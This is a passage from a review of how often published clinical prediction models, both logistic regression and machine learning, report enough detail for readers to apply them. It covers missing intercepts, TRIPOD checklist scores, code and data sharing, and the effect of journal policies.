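### Logistic regression and the missing intercept

For comparison, Boulesteix and colleagues counted how many papers on logistic regression gave readers enough information to apply the prediction rule. They searched the medical database PubMed for free-to-read clinical trial articles from 2014 and 2015 that mentioned a logistic regression prediction model. They excluded eight that had no prediction rule, leaving 122.

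| What the paper printed | Papers | Can a reader compute a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| All weights and the intercept | 53 | Yes |
| Odds ratios and the intercept | 2 | Yes, after converting them to weights |
| Weights without the intercept | 15 | No |
| Odds ratios without the intercept | 35 | No |
| Neither weights nor odds ratios | 17 | No |

Readers could apply 55 of the 122 rules, or 45 percent. Another 50 papers omitted only the intercept, and including it would have raised the share to 86 percent. Adding this one number is probably the easiest improvement for anyone who publishes a predictor.

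The 45 percent for logistic regression is much higher than the 7 percent for random forests, but Boulesteix and colleagues caution against a strict comparison. The two sets of papers came from different sources, and their data probably differed in complexity. The team also didn't check whether the logistic regression papers gave the units and preprocessing of their inputs, so the number of rules a reader could apply correctly may be lower.

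### Whether recent papers contain the model

Lee and colleagues examined 268 papers on developing prediction models, published in five leading radiology journals in 2022. They counted a regression model as available if the paper gave its formula, its weights or odds ratios, or a nomogram, a printed chart on which a doctor adds up points for each input. They counted a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) as available if readers could get both its trained weights and the code to run it. Of 120 regression models, 88 (73 percent) were available. Of 113 deep learning models, 13 (12 percent) were available, and 25 teams had released their training code.

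The increase from 45 percent in 2014 and 2015 to 73 percent is not evidence that reporting has improved, because Lee and colleagues did not require papers to report an intercept. In the older survey, 105 of the 122 papers (86 percent) would have met their definition.

A 2026 review, *Identification of cognitive impairment in patients with hypertension*, shows the same effect within one sample. Of its 17 studies, four gave enough information to calculate a patient's probability, eight gave part of it (such as a nomogram, a points score or weights without the other components), and five gave too little. Counting only the first four gives a rate of 24 percent. Adding the eight partial cases raises it to 71 percent, close to the radiology figure for regression.

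*Exploratory analysis of predictive models in the field of myelitis* (2025), a review of models for an inflammation of the spinal cord, sorted 11 studies by how much work a reader would need to do to use their models. One study offered a model that anyone could use directly. Four required readers to extract the details from the article and build the calculation themselves, which the review calls error-prone. The other six were unusable because they lacked core parameters or code.

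Lee and colleagues also checked whether the preprocessing software was available. Counting models of every kind, 107 of the 268 papers had an available model. That number fell to 100 when the team also required the preprocessing software to be open source or commercially available, and to 63, or 24 percent of the papers, when it accepted only open-source software. Counting available models alone therefore overstates how many predictors an outsider could run, especially one who can't afford commercial software.

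Reviewers who use the TRIPOD guidelines apply a stricter test. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored 53 studies that predicted the course of COVID-19, counting an item only if the paper reported every applicable part of it. Four of the 31 regression studies (13 percent) fully specified their model, as did 1 of the 22 machine learning studies (5 percent). Three of the machine learning studies met the item on data preparation, which covers preprocessing. By a looser measure in the same review, 42 percent of studies made their final model fully available.

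The COVID-19 studies may be worse than average because many teams wrote them in a hurry. One reviewer did most of the scoring. The machine learning studies were also scored against TRIPOD+AI, which came out in 2024, after all of them had appeared. But older studies had similar gaps under the original TRIPOD checklist. In *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues examined 152 studies from 2018 and 2019. Of the 116 studies to which the item on model specification applied, 6 (5 percent) fully specified their model. The review excluded predictors based only on genetic or molecular markers, so this rate doesn't cover most gene expression signatures. Of the 152 studies, 31 included an explanation of how to get a prediction for a new patient, often with a scoring rule or an online calculator.

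*The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* covers 121 studies from 2011 to 2020. Of the 111 that developed or extended a model, 49 (44 percent) presented the full model and 15 (14 percent) explained how to use it. No study met every item on the checklist.

The table shows how often papers came with their models. None of these rates depends on asking the authors for the model.

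| Survey | Models | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulesteix and colleagues | 122 logistic regressions, 2014–2015 | Weights or odds ratios, with the intercept | 45% |
| *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* | 111 prognostic models, 2011–2020 | Full model presented | 44% |
| Partheniadis and colleagues | 31 regression studies on COVID-19 | Full model, by TRIPOD | 13% |
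| Lee and colleagues | 120 regressions in radiology, 2022 | Formula, nomogram or weights; intercept not required | 73% |
| Boulesteix and colleagues | 30 random forests, 2014–2015 | Usable tool, or data and code | 7% |
| Andaur Navarro and colleagues | 116 machine learning studies, 2018–2019 | Full model, by TRIPOD | 5% |
| Partheniadis and colleagues | 22 machine learning studies on COVID-19 | Full model, by TRIPOD+AI | 5% |
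| Lee and colleagues | 113 deep learning models in radiology, 2022 | Trained weights and a way to run them | 12% |

For regression models, the success rate seems to depend more on the definition of success than on the year or the field. For machine learning models, the rate is between 5 and 12 percent in every survey, although the definitions differ as much as those for regression. This is fairly good evidence that most readers could not have applied a published machine learning predictor from this period without help from its authors. The newest papers in these four surveys are from 2022 or 2023, so the rates may have risen since.

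### What an overall checklist score reveals

Most TRIPOD reviews first give the average share of checklist items that papers report. Partheniadis and colleagues found that the regression studies reported 38 percent of the items and the machine learning studies 28 percent. The median was 39 percent for the studies from 2018 and 2019, and 44 percent in an earlier review of 146 studies from 2014.

Two other recent audits found much higher scores under TRIPOD+AI. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* (2026) reported a median score of 65 percent for 30 studies of oesophageal cancer. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* (2025) reported an average score of 60 percent for 28 studies of cancer patients.

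All 28 studies in the sexual health audit passed the item on specifying the model, while only 1 of the 22 COVID-19 studies did. The gap could reflect better reporting in newer papers, but differences in scoring probably explain much of it. Reporting is unlikely to be perfect in one small field and almost absent in another. The updated scoring system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* should make future audits easier to compare.

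A high overall score is also weak evidence that a model can be rebuilt, because most checklist items cover other things, such as the title, the funding and the limitations. In the oesophageal cancer audit, 97 percent of studies described how they built and tested their models, but only 47 percent explained how to calculate a prediction, 40 percent shared their full data and 23 percent provided the model code.

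### Sharing code and data

Sounack and colleagues found that 12 percent of the prediction studies they surveyed shared code. They downloaded and examined the code for 380 papers, or 10 percent of the survey. The rest of the papers that shared code were 75 that reported it in an appendix and 27 that used websites the team's software couldn't read. Only about 82 of the 380 listed package versions, or 2 percent of all the papers surveyed.

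The sample consisted of papers that cite TRIPOD or TRIPOD+AI and are free to read, and their authors probably care more about reporting than most. Sounack and colleagues therefore expect the rate for all prediction studies to be lower. Reviews of single fields give some support for a low rate:

- *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (2026) found that 65 of 371 studies (18 percent) shared code, including those that offered it on request. The rate was 16 percent for studies from 2017 to 2023 and 19 percent for the later ones.
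- In *Using machine learning methods to predict all-cause somatic hospitalizations in adults* (2024), 17 studies (15 percent) made their code available.
- In *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment* (2025), a review of cervical cancer research, 6 of 153 studies had available code and 20 had freely available data.

In *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, Wu, Wu and Sun (2026) searched 2,610 papers on AI in healthcare from 2018 to 2024 for links to code and the names of well-known public datasets. They found that 74 percent of the papers used private data or did not share their code. About 60 to 70 percent of papers from three specialised conferences used public data, compared with only 25 percent of papers from PubMed.

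The 74 percent is probably somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues read 30 of the papers and found that half used public data, while the automatic search had found a third because it recognised only datasets on its list. But the search also counted any link to a site such as GitHub as shared code, even if the code was incomplete or unrelated to the paper's method.

Where the data come from seems to affect whether authors release their code. *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research* (2024) examined 453 papers and found code for 62 percent of those that analysed existing data but only 36 percent of those that produced their own. Overall, about half of the papers shared code, four times the rate for prediction studies, so biomedical research as a whole is a poor guide to how often code is shared for predictors. Teams that work with their own patients' data, as most developers of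 clinical predictors do, may have more reasons not to share their code.

*Frequency of data and code sharing in medicine* pooled 105 earlier surveys covering about 2.1 million articles and found that 7 percent of medical articles since 2015 declared their data publicly available. *An assessment of data and code sharing in research* (2026) checked 400 papers on ageing. Half had no data statement, and 92 percent had no code statement. Reviewers could find the data for 63 percent of the papers that described their data as open, and the code for 81 percent of those that described their code as open. If the same 63 percent held across medicine, outsiders could find the data for 4 or 5 of every 100 articles.

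Files that readers can find may still not work, as with most of the biomedical notebooks described earlier. Readers can't multiply the success rate for those notebooks by the 12 percent for shared code, because the two figures come from different sets of papers.

### Rebuilding gene signatures to compare them

Researchers who compare published signatures have to rebuild them first. In *Comparative meta-analysis of prognostic gene signatures for late-stage ovarian cancer*, Waldron, Haibe-Kains and colleagues (2014) searched the literature systematically and found 14 models that predict how long patients with the disease will survive. They checked whether they could reimplement each model as originally described, then measured how well it predicted survival in independent data. They published their code, so other teams did not have to repeat the work.

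*Decentralized Learning Framework of Meta-Survival Analysis for Developing Robust Prognostic Signatures*, a later study, used that code to recreate the same groups of patients. It left out one dataset because the paper behind it, by Dressman and colleagues, had been retracted. It measured performance with the C-index, the share of patient pairs in which the predictor gave the higher risk to the patient who died first. Guessing gives 0.5. The ten best of the older models scored between 0.55 and 0.61, and the study's own signature scored 0.62.

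These are weak results for the best ten models in the field. A team that rebuilds a signature may find that it barely predicts anything, and journals and readers need to know that too. Without usable descriptions, nobody could have ranked the models against each other, and the performance figure for each would still be the one from its own paper.

### Whether policies and checklists help

The most encouraging evidence is that papers share code more often when they cite TRIPOD+AI, the newer of the two TRIPOD checklists and the only one with an item on code. Among papers from 2025, Sounack and colleagues found that 30 of 101 (30 percent) that cited only TRIPOD+AI shared code, against 42 of 356 (12 percent) that cited only the older version. The difference is too large to be chance, and a general trend towards sharing can't explain it because all the papers are from the same year.

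The new checklist may still not have caused it. Authors who had already switched to a guideline from 2024 may follow good practice anyway, publish in journals with stricter rules, or come from computing groups where sharing is normal. Similarly, in the review of hospitalisation models, the nine studies that reported using TRIPOD each scored between 16 and 19 out of 20 on reporting, which the review considers generally better than the rest. But careful authors are more likely to look for a checklist, so these scores don't show that the checklist improved the papers.

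Journals that give authors guidance on code have the highest sharing rates. They include *npj Digital Medicine*, *Nature Communications*, *PLOS Digital Health* and *PLOS Medicine*. In each of the two PLOS journals, 10 of 19 papers shared code. But Sounack and colleagues found that journals with higher sharing rates did not necessarily have better repositories. Authors can evidently satisfy a code-sharing rule with code that is hard to run.

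Requiring authors to share code also doesn't ensure that readers can get the trained model. Lee and colleagues name *Radiology* as a journal with this requirement. In 2022, readers could get the model for 2 of its 21 deep learning papers (10 percent), compared with 11 of 92 (12 percent) in the other four journals. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

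Some journals' data-sharing policies fail because nobody enforces them. *Nature Genetics* had required authors to deposit microarray data since 2002, but missing data were still the main obstacle when Ioannidis and colleagues tried to reproduce analyses from its 2005 and 2006 papers. Of the 53 COVID-19 studies, 44 appeared in journals with a policy on sharing data, and 21 of those journals' policies also covered code. Sixteen studies reported following TRIPOD, and seven included a completed checklist. Only four appeared in journals that recommended the guideline.

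Authors may also benefit from sharing. Wu and colleagues found that papers with public data and code averaged 110 percent more citations than papers with neither. Well-known groups may both share more and attract more citations, so an author shouldn't expect posting a repository to double their citations. Wu and colleagues also note that the citation counts of papers with and without code overlap so much that individual researchers may not notice a difference.

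None of these comparisons follows one journal before and after it introduced a rule, which would be a better test. *PLOS Medicine* may soon make that test possible. *Requiring code sharing to strengthen transparency and trust in research*, published in May 2026, explains the journal's new requirement that authors share their code at publication. The earlier rate of 10 in 19 is a rough baseline, and a useful follow-up would count how many of the new repositories contain a model that others can apply.
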